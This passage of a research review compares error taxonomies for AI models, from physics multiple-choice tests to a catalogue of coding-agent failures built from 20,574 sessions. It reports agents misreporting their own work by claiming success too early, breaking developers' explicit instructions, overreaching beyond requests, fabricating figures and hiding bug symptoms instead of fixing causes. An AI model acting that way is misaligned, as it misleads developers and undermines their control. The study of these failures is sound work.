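The models matched one another more often. All three made errors on items 4, 10, 16 and 20, and their most common wrong option was the same on three of these (C on item 4, A on item 10 and B on item 20). With three wrong options per item, three models would all agree by chance on about one item in nine. This evidence is thin because two of the models come from the same company and Gemini 3 Flash gave only two wrong answers on each of the three items. On item 20, only one of its two wrong answers was B.

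A much larger study found more overlap with students. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, used 3,202 four-option questions from six subject areas, each answered by at least 50 students. They tested ten Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. When a model was wrong, they checked whether it had picked the students' most popular wrong answer, which would happen a third of the time by chance.

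The result depended on how Liu and colleagues obtained the model's answer. When the model was given all the options and picked a letter, it matched the students in 49% to 59% of its errors. When they instead calculated the probability the model assigned to the text of each option on its own, the figure fell to between 39% and 44%. Presenting the options side by side may make the most tempting one stand out to both models and students.

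A student and a model can choose the same wrong option without sharing a misconception. Multiple-choice questions usually include one wrong option that sounds more plausible than the rest, and a careless student and a small model may both choose it for that reason alone. Liu and colleagues also found only moderate correlations, of 0.28 to 0.37, between the probabilities that models gave to wrong options and how often students chose them.

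The two studies are compatible. Liu and colleagues used small or older models, for which the wording of the options was a large part of the problem. On the relativity test, the models mostly went wrong by misreading a picture, which has no obvious connection with the wrong answers that tempt students. To find out whether a taxonomy of student misconceptions would suit a model, a developer should first check what sort of errors the model makes.

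*HumanSightBench* (2026) provides newer evidence that models fail on the same questions. It covers 21 visual abilities, such as counting and tracking objects. Eight models each tried its 2,876 items three times, and all eight failed 461 of them (16%) on every run. This points to shared weaknesses, but each model may have given a different wrong answer to an item, and a faulty answer key would produce the same result. The models also had different strengths. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the benchmark's developers added later, ranked first outright on 11 of the abilities but behind Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception.

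### Right answers with the wrong picture

Item 15 is the most awkward result for mastery scoring. Gemini 3 Flash chose the correct option in all 30 runs but described the picture incorrectly in 23 of them, and Gemini 3 Pro was also right every time but misdescribed it in 25. Tufino and colleagues explain that the misreading affected only one of the wrong options, so it didn't stop the models from finding the right one. All three models also misread the picture on item 3, and again this didn't lead them to a wrong answer.

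GPT-5.2 correctly answered item 16, about the surface of the water in a container sliding down a rough slope, in only one of 30 runs. In that run, its reasoning implied that the water would tilt more steeply than the slope, which is physically impossible. It then also misread the picture, which led it to the correct letter.

Mastery scoring gives full marks to all of these answers, which is reasonable for comparing how many questions each model gets right. But it is a problem if someone takes the score to mean that the model can read this kind of diagram, because with slightly different options the same misreading could lead to a wrong answer.

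Students get right answers through faulty reasoning too. Smith and colleagues describe children who decide that 3.671 is greater than 3.4 by ignoring the decimal points and comparing 3,671 with 34. Their answer is right, but by the same method they would conclude that 3.67 is greater than 3.8. A test with only the first pair would not reveal the mistake.

Diagnosis can also miss these errors if coders read only the wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash gave 19 wrong answers on the whole test, fewer than the 23 flawed descriptions in its answers to item 15, which were all marked right. Tufino and colleagues found these flaws because they coded every answer, 1,631 right and 259 wrong. Coding a random sample of the right answers would have taken less work and would almost certainly have revealed an error this common.

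Tufino and colleagues stress that they coded what the models wrote and make no claim about what happened inside them. Gemini 3 Flash may have written a poor description and still used the picture correctly when choosing its answer. The distinction hardly matters for a student using the model as a tutor, because the student reads the explanation.

### New versions and easier questions

These models are now out of date. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, less than four months after its release, so Tufino and colleagues had to use its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, when they repeated the test with other settings. Accuracy on item 20 rose from 13% to 100%, eliminating the error that had accounted for 26 of the old model's 72 wrong answers. Accuracy on item 4 fell from 40% to 17%.

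The new model ran at a different temperature and reasoning level, which may explain part of the change. Temperature alone seemed to matter for Gemini 3 Flash, whose accuracy on item 16 dropped from 57% to 23% when the researchers raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0. An error count from one version at one setting therefore poorly predicts the errors of another version or setting, though the error categories may still be useful.

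Recent models still have trouble with pictures. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a photo have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. This supports Tufino and colleagues' general conclusion about reasoning, despite the exceptions in their own data.

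The 73% is a slightly different kind of figure from theirs, because Kelly and colleagues designed each question to test a single skill, and a failure is taken to point to that skill. Nobody has to code the answers, so the diagnosis takes little work and is repeatable. But a model that saw the mugs clearly and misunderstood the word "forefront" would presumably still be counted as failing at perception. Both figures also depend on how many pictures a test contains, so neither shows that most errors by language models are visual.

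Kelly and colleagues arranged the questions in families of four close variants. The five best models each reached 100% when one success per family was enough, but averaged 86% when they had to succeed consistently across variants and repeated tries. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%. On these questions, the strongest models' remaining errors look more like slips than like GPT-5.2's fixed misreading of item 4. The researchers chose original questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed, so ordinary easy questions would probably produce fewer errors.

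Slips are harder to put into a taxonomy because a coder who reads one run per question will record some and miss others, and a second batch of runs will give different counts. Repeating each question, as both studies did, at least shows which errors are stable enough to be worth naming.

Multiple-choice tests also make errors look more uniform than they would be in written answers, because everyone who is wrong has to choose from the same few options. On item 17, GPT-5.2 concluded in 12 runs that a pendulum in free fall would move in a straight line. That was not an option, so it chose "parabolic motion" as the closest. A grader who saw only the answer letters would have recorded a mistaken belief about parabolas. Students who write their own answers can make more varied errors, as the Colorado mechanics test showed.

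## A catalogue of coding-agent failures built from 20,574 sessions

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a software project. Its mistakes range from a mistyped command to the loss of users' data. They aren't limited to a few printed options, as wrong answers were on the relativity test, so researchers who want a taxonomy have to work out the categories from records of what agents did. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy from 20,574 sessions in 1,639 projects. The logs, which developers had made public, record their work with agents such as Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code between September 2024 and April 2026.

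### Finding failures in chat logs

Tang and colleagues counted a failure only if the developer visibly objected to something or corrected it. This kept the researchers' own opinions about good code out of the count, but it left out every mistake that developers fixed quietly or never noticed. Developers usually complain when an agent ignores an instruction, but they may not complain about a small bug.

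GPT-5.4 read each whole session and recorded every failure it found, with quotations from the log. It produced 29,896 records, many of them wrong. In a sample of 100, the researchers found that the model sometimes criticised an agent for behaviour the developer had accepted, or assumed an agent had skipped work that the log would not have shown anyway. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 compare each record with its quotations, which reduced the total to 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% to be genuine failures.

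The second pass depended heavily on its instructions, which defined eight kinds of invalid record. In a test without those definitions, GPT-5.4 kept 74% of the records instead of 56%. The researchers read 30 of the extra records and found that 27 were false alarms.

### Three rounds of codebook revision

Taxonomies like this usually start with open coding. Researchers read examples without a fixed list of categories, write a short label for each problem and then group the labels. The resulting list of groups, with definitions, is called a codebook.

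Two researchers independently open-coded 100 random records and merged their lists into a draft codebook. GPT-5.4 then applied it to all the records, and the researchers read ten from each category to decide whether to split, merge or redefine it. They paid particular attention to the "other" category, which would contain any failures the codebook had missed. In the second round they clarified or renamed four categories. In the third they merged "inconsistent instruction" into "underspecified instruction", because it covered only 0.11% of records and overlapped with the larger category. They then saw no need for further changes.

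That is reasonable evidence that the list covers the common failures, but not that each category contains only one kind of failure. If a distinct problem made up 5% of a category, a random sample of ten records would include no examples of it about 60% of the time.

| Symptom | What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer constraint violation | Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
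| Misread developer intent | Acted on a wrong reading of the request | 27.0% |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | Misreported its own work, often by claiming success too early | 22.6% |
| Faulty implementation | Wrote incorrect code | 17.8% |
| Wrong project diagnosis | Misunderstood the code or the problem | 11.6% |
| Self-initiated overreach | Did more than the developer had asked | 10.2% |
| Operational execution error | Ran a malformed command or misused a tool | 2.9% |

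The shares add up to more than 100% because 30% of episodes have more than one symptom. Only 0.34% ended up under "other".

### One episode through the labels

Each episode also gets labels for its cause, outcome and resolution. In one session, a developer asked why slide 2 was showing in landscape. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the document's aspect ratio to 4:3. The developer replied, "i want the whole presentation 16:9 landscape".

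| Label | GPT-5.4's choice | Why it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Self-initiated overreach, and misread developer intent | The developer had asked a question, and the agent edited the file |
| Cause | Scope overreach | The edit went beyond the question |
| Damage severity | System damage, easily reversed | The agent had changed the document, but one edit would undo it |
| Damage location | Code or current task | The change affected only the slides |
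| Resolution | Unknown | The quoted messages do not show a fix |

The symptom labels come straight from the messages, but the cause is much less certain, because nothing in the log rules out any of three possible labels. The codebook defines "scope overreach" as knowing what the developer wanted and choosing to do more, which is hard to reconcile with a symptom of misreading what the developer wanted. Another coder might choose "underspecified instruction", since people often ask why something is happening when they mean "please fix it". "Premature action" could also be defended, because the agent could have asked before editing.

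### How often the coders agreed

To check GPT-5.4's labels, two researchers independently labelled 100 random records and then settled their differences. Agreement means choosing exactly the same label or set of labels. The researchers used separate samples of 29 for damage location and 34 for who resolved the problem, which both apply to few episodes.

| Label | Researchers agreed before discussion | GPT-5.4 matched the settled label |
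|---|---|---|
| Symptom | 79% | 84% |
| Cause | 65% | 72% |
| Damage severity | 71% | 64% |
| Damage location | 76% | 86% |
| Whether the problem was resolved | 92% | 96% |
| Who resolved it | 85% | 88% |
| Average | 78% | 82% |

Tang and colleagues report percent agreement instead of Cohen's kappa because the categories are lopsided, but this imbalance can make percent agreement misleadingly high. GPT-5.4 labelled 91% of episodes as having an unknown resolution. If the researchers used the labels in similar proportions, chance alone would produce 83% agreement, and their 92% agreement on resolution would correspond to a kappa of about 0.53. The same calculation gives about 0.55 for cause and 0.74 for symptom. Judging whether a problem was resolved looks like the easiest task in the table by percent agreement, but it may have been no more reliable than naming a cause.

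Damage severity is the label most like a score. Coders choose from an ordered scale that goes from no damage, through wasted effort or lost trust, to damage that is easy or hard to reverse. They can also mark the outcome as not visible. The researchers agreed on severity less often than on the symptom, and GPT-5.4 did worse on it than on any other label. This suggests that scoring can be unreliable too, not just diagnosis. Coders can see in the log that an agent broke an instruction, but they may have to guess whether a bad edit reached the project and how much work it took to undo. Translation annotators also often disagreed about whether an error was major or minor.

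The low accuracy also casts doubt on one of the study's main findings, that 90.5% of episodes only wasted developers' effort or reduced their trust. Suppose GPT-5.4 gave that label to about 90 of the 100 test records. Only 64 of its severity labels were right, so at least 26 of those 90 were wrong, and that label's share of the settled labels was at most about 74%. The paper doesn't report which labels the researchers preferred. However, when Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the analysis on 500 sessions, it differed from GPT-5.4 mainly over whether an episode had damaged the project or only wasted effort, and GPT-5.4 was more conservative. Reversible damage may therefore be more common than the published 8.4%.

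### Causes that restate the symptom

Some of the cause labels suggest a remedy. "Premature action", or acting before looking at enough of the project, accounts for 41% of wrong diagnoses, so developers could try making the agent read the relevant files before it proposes a fix. Underspecified instructions caused 44% of the episodes where the agent misread the developer's intent. A clearer request from the developer or a question from the agent might have prevented those.

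The most common cause, "instruction-following failure", is less informative. Coders use it when an agent did not follow a clear instruction and they can find no more specific reason. They gave it as the cause of 74% of constraint violations, where it only repeats that the agent broke an instruction. Similarly, they gave "scope overreach" as the cause of 67% of cases of "self-initiated overreach".

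"Instruction-following failure" covers 36.5% of all episodes, and "cannot determine" covers 26.9%. Some episodes have two causes, but at least 57% have no label other than these two. GPT-5.4 was told to choose "cannot determine" instead of speculating, and it did so for about half of the episodes involving faulty code or inaccurate self-reports, where the explanation often lies in files or test results that the log does not include.

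The causes GPT-5.4 assigned also depended on the prompt. It normally assigned all the labels in one response. When Tang and colleagues used a separate prompt for each label on 500 episodes, it gave the same cause only 61% of the time, about as often as two people agreed. The researchers argue that the two labels are hard to separate, since an annotator has to decide what went wrong before deciding why.

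### Taxonomies of other agents

Other researchers have built taxonomies for different kinds of agents, and the number of categories varies widely. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) covers systems in which a language model plans a task, calls tools and reacts to the results. Its examples come from research papers and from problems developers reported on GitHub. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), from the electronics company OPPO, classifies failures in long reports that agents write after searching the web. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines failed attempts to fix reported bugs in Python projects.

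| Taxonomy | Categories | Who coded | Agreement | Check on further material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 7 symptoms and 7 causes, counting "cannot determine" | Two researchers, then GPT-5.4 | 79% for symptom and 65% for cause before discussion | Similar results with a second model on 500 of the sessions |
| Li and colleagues | 65 types in 16 families | One main annotator, a second for samples, and DeepSeek-V3.1 | Kappa of 0.3–0.4 in a pilot, later 0.65–0.72 for failure type | 68 of 69 failures from later papers fitted |
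| The OPPO team | 14 in 3 groups | Five language models proposed concepts, and three experts annotated samples | Alpha of 0.82 and 0.85 between people and a model, for the 3 groups | No new categories in 36 records from two further agents |
| Liu and colleagues | 25 in 9 groups | Four annotators | Kappa of 0.72–0.77 before discussion | No new categories while coding 150 cases |

The checks suggest that the lists are fairly complete, but an error can fall into a category that describes it only loosely. Li and colleagues' list includes general categories for failures whose source is clear but whose exact type is not, so few failures could fall outside it. Only "context collapse" did. The OPPO team's two further agents worked on the same set of research tasks as the agents used to build the taxonomy, which makes similar failures more likely.

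The OPPO team's open coding shows how much a list of failures depends on which model drafts it. Given reports from the same group of agents, DeepSeek-V3.1 proposed 197 failure concepts, while Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 proposed 17 each. Merging similar concepts and dropping rare ones cut the lists to between 8 and 21. People and models together then reduced the combined list to 14. During this work, the experts held about five hours of discussion after each of three rounds of annotation, and agreement rose from round to round. The published agreement scores (alphas) cover only the broad groups of reasoning, retrieval and generation, so they don't show whether annotators can tell "lack of analytical depth" from "limited analytical scope".

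The name of one of the OPPO team's categories, "strategic content fabrication", also implies a motive. It was the most common failure, at 19%. In one example, an agent gave an investor's annual return as 30.2% over two decades, although such figures are not generally public. A coder can establish that the number is unsupported, but the definition also requires that the agent produced it to create a false impression of credibility, which a coder can't establish from the report.

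The failures a taxonomy covers depend on the systems its researchers studied. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a taxonomy of 14 categories of failure in teams of cooperating agents, based on 1,642 records of such teams. When Li and colleagues matched their own 65 types to MAST's categories, 63% of their GitHub failures belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. Many of these involved broken tools and outside services. MAST, however, makes finer distinctions about how agents coordinate.

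Even deciding whether a failure fits MAST was difficult. Li and colleagues also inspected 50 failures individually and judged that 39 did not fit, compared with 33 when matching by type. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50, a kappa of only about 0.32.

### Agreement after calibration

In Li and colleagues' pilot, agreement was low because coders interpreted the detailed categories differently. The researchers then rewrote the definitions and added rules for borderline cases. For instance, a failure that started with a misunderstood goal belongs to the goal-setting stage, even if it only became visible in the final answer. A second annotator with 14 years of experience in computer science practised on separate examples, then labelled 150 GitHub failures and 80 from research papers without seeing the earlier labels. Agreement with the original labels on the type of failure was 0.65 for the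 GitHub failures and 0.72 for those from papers.

The wording had improved and the annotator had practised, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Someone who received only the finished codebook would have the better wording without the practice. Coders who wrote a codebook also remember cases they discussed and decisions they never wrote into the definitions, so their agreement is even weaker evidence of how a newcomer would do. Liu and colleagues' kappa of 0.72 to 0.77 came from four people with at least five years' experience in software research or development. They spent about 620 hours on 150 cases, roughly four hours per case, and at least two of them coded each case.

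A language model can partly stand in for the newcomer. GPT-5.4 matched the settled symptom labels 84% of the time when given only Tang and colleagues' definitions and a sample of the output format. But the researchers had revised the codebook after reading GPT-5.4's provisional labels, so the wording may suit that model better than it would suit a newcomer.

Agreement between a model and a person can also come from the labelling process. In Li and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3.1 agreed with the main annotator on the type of GitHub failures at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.65 between the two human annotators. A language model suggested possible labels during the process, which may have drawn the main annotator towards the model's choices. The second annotator did not see the suggestions.

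### Three models and the same wrong diagnosis

AI judges often agree with one another more than with people when they score answers, and the same happened when they diagnosed school pupils' errors. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) had people and models diagnose wrong or incomplete answers in transcripts of online maths lessons. They could attribute an answer to uncertainty, information taken from another problem, the wrong choice of operation, a conceptual gap or a slip in carrying out the right method. They could also decide that the transcript didn't contain enough information for a diagnosis.

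Two researchers practised on examples from a pool of 330, assigning more than 500 labels between them. Each then labelled the same 100 new examples, and they still disagreed on 29. They settled these in about 90 minutes, without seeing the models' labels. The models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5, received the full codebook and 17 worked examples.

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
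| The two researchers before discussion | 0.59 |
| Each model with the settled labels | 0.52–0.60 |
| The models with one another | 0.76–0.78 |
| The majority vote of the models with the settled labels | 0.57 |

Each model agreed with the settled labels about as well as the researchers had agreed with each other. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a newer model, did no better at its maximum reasoning setting, with a kappa of 0.59.

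The models tended to make the same mistake: whatever the right category was, they most often erred by diagnosing a conceptual gap, so a majority vote didn't help. They labelled 9% to 10% of cases as having too little evidence for a diagnosis, compared with 21% for the researchers. In one case, a pupil correctly worked out two steps of a division before the recording became unclear. The researchers left the case undiagnosed, while all three models reported a conceptual gap. A teacher who acted on that diagnosis could reteach something the pupil already understood.

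Cohn and colleagues deliberately chose many hard cases, and two other researchers might have settled some of them differently. The direction of the errors is still a warning for anyone using models to classify other models' failures. Tang and colleagues' data do not show the same pattern of agreement between models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 chose the same cause for 60% of a fixed set of episodes, slightly below the 65% for people. But the paper doesn't compare how often the researchers and GPT-5.4 chose "cannot determine", so it could have missed a shared tendency to diagnose too readily.

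### Whether a category predicts anything

Tang and colleagues found some evidence that a failure's category helps predict the next failure on the same project. When two consecutive sessions both contained a failure, an operational execution error was about four times as likely as usual in the second session if the first had one. Faulty implementation was 1.6 times as likely as usual to recur, and all seven symptoms recurred more often than expected by chance.

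A failure may stem from the project as much as from the agent. In one episode, an agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's version of Windows PowerShell did not accept. The developer will probably use the same software the next day, and a new session may repeat the mistake. Recording the type of shell in the project's standing instructions might prevent this, so the category is useful here even though it gives little information about the model.

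The symptoms also persisted as companies updated their agents. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of failures per developer message fell. Constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports grew as a share of the remaining failures, while wrong diagnoses, overreach and faulty code shrank as a share. Most of the logs do not record which model the agent used, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a particular failure carried over from one model to its successor. They had also built the codebook from sessions across the whole period, so this comparison did not test it on new systems.

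Li and colleagues compared the source their taxonomy assigns to a failure with where developers fixed it. If a tool call fails because the agent made up an argument, the source is the agent. If the request was valid but the outside service was down, the source is external. In a sample of 50 failures, 17 had a visible fix. Of these, developers had fixed all ten external failures outside the agent and four of the seven agent failures in the agent. If the source label were unrelated to the location of the fix, a match this close would occur about 1.5% of the time. However, the evidence for a failure could include its fix, so annotators may have known where the fix was before they chose the source. A fair test would hide the fix until they had chosen.

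Liu and colleagues also used their taxonomy to try to prevent failures. They took 108 bugs that an agent called OpenHands had failed to fix and added a second agent to review its plans and progress. The reviewer's prompt named and explained each category in the taxonomy. The two agents together fixed 24 of the 108 bugs. In six of those 24, OpenHands had originally misread the output of a test, which was the most common failure the system overcame. In another five, it had hidden the symptom of a bug instead of fixing the cause.

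This shows that a reviewer can help, but not that the taxonomy does, because Liu and colleagues did not report results for a reviewer without it. They also did not report results for giving the original agent another try, which might have fixed some of the bugs by luck. They did compare their system with OpenHands running on a newer model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which fixed only seven of the 108, so luck is less likely to explain all 24 fixes.

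One of the repaired bugs may have been put in the wrong category. The agent had to pass security settings to a database program and tried to do it on the command line, but the program expects them in environment variables. Liu and colleagues use this as their example of "insufficient domain knowledge". However, the reviewer corrected the mistake, and both agents ran on the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the model apparently had the information and the first agent had not used it. A developer who took the label literally might have looked for more training data on databases, when a request to check the plan was enough to fix the bug.

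A model's written reasoning can leave out part of how it reached its answer, just as students who think aloud in an interview skip steps. An interviewer can ask about a gap, but the student may only guess at the answer. Researchers can check a coding agent more directly by restoring the project to its state before the failure and running the agent again with one thing changed. In the slide episode, they could make it clear that the developer wanted only an explanation. If the agent then left the file alone in most runs, the ambiguous request would be a likely cause. If it still edited the file, "scope overreach" would be the better label.
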